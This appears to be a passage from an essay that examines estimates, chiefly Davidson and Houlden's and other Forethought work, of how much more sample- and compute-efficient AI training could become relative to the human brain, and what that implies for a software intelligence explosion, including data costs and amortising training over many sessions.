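This is a reduction of about 4.7 orders of magnitude in computation, close to the 4.5 that Tamay Besiroglu calculated for Davidson and Houlden. But the network that uses less computation needs over eight times as much data, so the largest item on their list would raise training-compute efficiency while lowering sample efficiency. The earlier calculation showed the opposite trade-off, in which an infinitely large network could manage with 8.5 times less data.

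Taken literally, this result means that a network with about 260 million parameters could match an educated adult after 8.4 billion data points. Patel and Han trained networks of roughly that size on six billion tokens, and those networks fell far short of that level. The formula clearly doesn't describe the brain well, and the brain's best ratio of data to size could be very different. Davidson and Houlden call their use of the formula a naive extrapolation, and their range for this item starts at only tenfold.

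### Disputes over the estimate

Other items on the list have even less evidence. On the forum LessWrong, a reader discussing *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* asked why a better learning method should save 3-fold to 30-fold rather than 3 million-fold. Davidson replied that he had interviewed people about possible improvements, asked them to guess how large each would be, and had others review the results. He called this item "especially ungrounded" and agreed that the overall range should be wider.

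Lukas Finnveden, another participant, didn't find 14 orders of magnitude so extreme as a limit on what any technology could do, because the cost of a transistor fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson answered that transistors started out much worse than what evolution had produced, whereas these improvements would start from the brain's level.

Epoch AI had found no case where it was confident that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a fixed level of performance by much more than a factor of 100. Finnveden pointed out that this measures how little computation a developer needs to reproduce an old result, where there may be less room for improvement. The list is about getting better results from the same computation, which is harder to measure. Davidson accepted that the lack of precedent is therefore weaker evidence against a distant limit.

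Davidson and Houlden use their estimate to simulate what happens after AI systems take over AI research, with hardware held fixed. They find about a 60 percent chance of more than three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten years' worth. When Davidson raised the upper limit from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the brain, the chance of compressing ten years into one rose by about ten percentage points. The result for three years hardly changed, because even the lower end of their range leaves room for six years of progress.

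Forethought's earlier figures were similar. Davidson and colleagues estimate the room for improvement beyond the brain at about seven orders of magnitude and the total at about 12. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives the same figures. These estimates do not independently confirm one another, because they come from the same organisation and use the same kind of reasoning.

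### What developers would have to do

Davidson and Houlden count data as software, along with algorithms and everything else except additional computing power. Their total therefore doesn't depend on why people learn efficiently, but the reason affects how developers could reach that total and what it would cost.

If the algorithm account is right, research alone could close the gap to the brain, because enough data already exist. Testing candidate algorithms would also take fairly little compute. A training run on the scale of a human lifetime takes 10^24 operations, about three times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3, so 10^28 operations would be enough for 10,000 such runs. Progress could also be sudden. A laboratory that found an algorithm as good as the brain's could use the same amount of compute as before and gain four orders of magnitude in effective compute at once, equal to about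 four years of progress at recent rates. It could then make further gains by improving the data, since on this account the data people learn from are not especially good.

The brain's algorithm might still run badly on computer chips. Evolution developed the brain's algorithm and hardware together, and chips have their own limits, such as how quickly they can fetch data from memory.

If the data-and-interaction account is right, the brain is weaker evidence that a better algorithm exists, since existing algorithms might do as well with the data and interaction that a child gets. There would also be less room to improve on human data than Davidson and Houlden assume, because a child's data would already be very good. Developers would have to produce comparable data for their models, which would require computation, experts' time or waiting.

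Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation because a model makes many attempts to find a few good solutions to learn from. Experts' time is already a large expense. According to *The data black hole at the center of AI*, each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples, explain their reasoning and draw up grading criteria, and the companies that supply this material earn billions of dollars a year. Waiting is hardest to avoid when the answer comes from the physical world, since a crop, for example, takes a season to grow however fast the AI system runs.

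At 2,000 words an hour, a childhood's worth of conversation, or 200 million words, would take 100,000 hours and cost $10 million at $100 an hour. If existing algorithms lacked only this conversation, a large laboratory could easily pay for it. But a tutor also has to respond to what the learner sees and wants, so the laboratory might have to supply a body, or a convincing simulation of one, which the $10 million doesn't cover.

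Children may instead learn from less data because they choose it well. A rule for choosing data would count as software, like the rest of the algorithm, but its value would depend on how quickly the learner gets answers. A model can run a piece of code in seconds, but finding out whether a drug is safe in the long term may take years, however well the question is chosen. The experiments on adults also suggest that choosing data well reduces the amount needed only modestly, by a factor of two to six in simple tasks.

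### Dividing up the four orders of magnitude

The true explanation is probably a mixture. Suppose that the 10,000-fold gap in computation is the product of one saving from the brain's algorithm and another from its data. If researchers matched the brain's algorithm but went on using existing data, the cost of training would depend on how the gap divides:

| Saving from the algorithm | Saving from the data | Operations with the brain's algorithm and existing data |
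|---|---|---|
| 10,000-fold | none | 10^24 |
| 100-fold | 100-fold | 10^26 |
| 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 10^27 |
| none | 10,000-fold | 10^28 |

In the even split in the second row, research reduces the compute needed for training from 10^28 to 10^26 operations, and data as good as a child's would reduce it further to 10^24. But if producing those data takes 10^25 operations, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, and the laboratory has reduced its compute about 900-fold instead of 10,000-fold.

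That loss shrinks if several models can use the same data. With ten models, each one's share of the computation needed to produce the data is 10^24 operations, and its total is 2 × 10^24, a 5,000-fold reduction. Many students can use the same well-written textbook, but a tutor's replies to one student's mistakes are less useful to another, as the experiments with yoked learners showed. The computation needed for good data therefore depends on whether children benefit more from good examples or from examples fitted to them.

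The last two rows would require much better data than anyone has tested in large-scale training, where newer web text gave about a 12-fold saving. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that developers may have to use significant computation to generate high-quality data, which they didn't need to do when they could collect text people had already written. If so, progress on fixed hardware would be slower than in their simulation.

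### Simulated teachers and parallel copies

AI teachers might provide interaction for relatively little compute. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token does about 2 × 10^12 operations per token. If it generated 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each token it gave a student, 200 million tokens of teaching would take about 4 × 10^23 operations, less than half of what the student's own training would take at the brain's level of efficiency. This assumes that a good enough teacher already exists, but Llama's corrections helped the student models in the BabyLM competition only a little.

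Parallel copies could also give a model more interaction than any child gets. If 100 million people each talk to an assistant for ten minutes a day, its copies take part in about 17 million hours of conversation daily, as many hours as 160 people spend awake before they turn 18. But most users want help with a task and aren't trying to teach the assistant, so an hour of their conversation may teach it less than an hour with a parent teaches a child. Copies also can't speed up lessons that have to come in order, because a model can't begin the second lesson until it has learned the first.

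In the LessWrong discussion, Davidson called the treatment of data one of the biggest weaknesses of his model and of most thinking about the subject. Automated researchers would have to find new sources of data, build virtual environments and produce demonstrations themselves, and they are unlikely to find anything as convenient as the internet. But he thought they might get much better data than internet text, which is poorly suited to teaching many practical tasks.

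Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that reinforcement learning can already produce data of superhuman quality, and that AI systems could produce still better examples by thinking for longer. It also argues that running out of human data would make each step of progress harder by about the same proportion, so progress could still accelerate even if every step took 50 percent longer.

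For example, suppose three steps would otherwise take 12, 9 and 6.75 months, each a quarter shorter than the one before. If each takes 50 percent longer, they take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, and each is still a quarter shorter than the last. This pattern holds only if the delay stays roughly proportional to the length of the step. If later steps depended more and more on slow feedback from the real world, the multiplier might rise from 1.5 to 2 for the second step and 2.7 for the third. All three steps would then take about 18 months, and progress would no longer accelerate.

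### Spreading the cost of training

AI may not need to learn as efficiently as people do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel imagines someone who has to read every public repository on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, to become a competent developer. Nobody would pay to train her, because she could work on only one project at a time. But a company can train a model this wastefully and still make money, because it spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

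A person who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours in total. An AI system that took 10,000 times as much computation to train would have to do 10,000 times as much work, or 800 million hours, to bring its training computation per hour of work down to the person's level. At a company with 1,000 researchers, the system that Davidson and Houlden describe would do the work of 900,000 people, so it would reach 800 million hours in about five months. For widely used skills, then, developers could make up for the whole gap in computation without improving the algorithm or the data, provided that they could afford the training and had enough data for it.

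Spreading the cost works less well for knowledge that few people need. A small firm's own procedures provide few examples to learn from and few sessions to spread the cost over. Patel thinks that laboratories can train models on the common tasks of engineers, analysts and accountants, but that some jobs, including software engineering, involve unfamiliar problems every day. He would bet that overall demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he argued that building skills into models one by one would make little sense if developers were close to a learner that could pick them up on the job as people do.

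According to Patel, laboratories plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve the problem of sample efficiency. Forethought expects the first AI systems that match human researchers to be faster and more numerous, but worse at generalising and less sample-efficient. Their speed and numbers would help with small experiments, which the systems could run by the thousand, but would help less with experiments as large as the biggest training runs, which Davidson and Houlden consider the most important kind. A laboratory can run only a few of these at a time on fixed hardware, so a researcher has to learn as much as possible from each result. Poor sample efficiency could therefore slow the research that laboratories are counting on to improve it.
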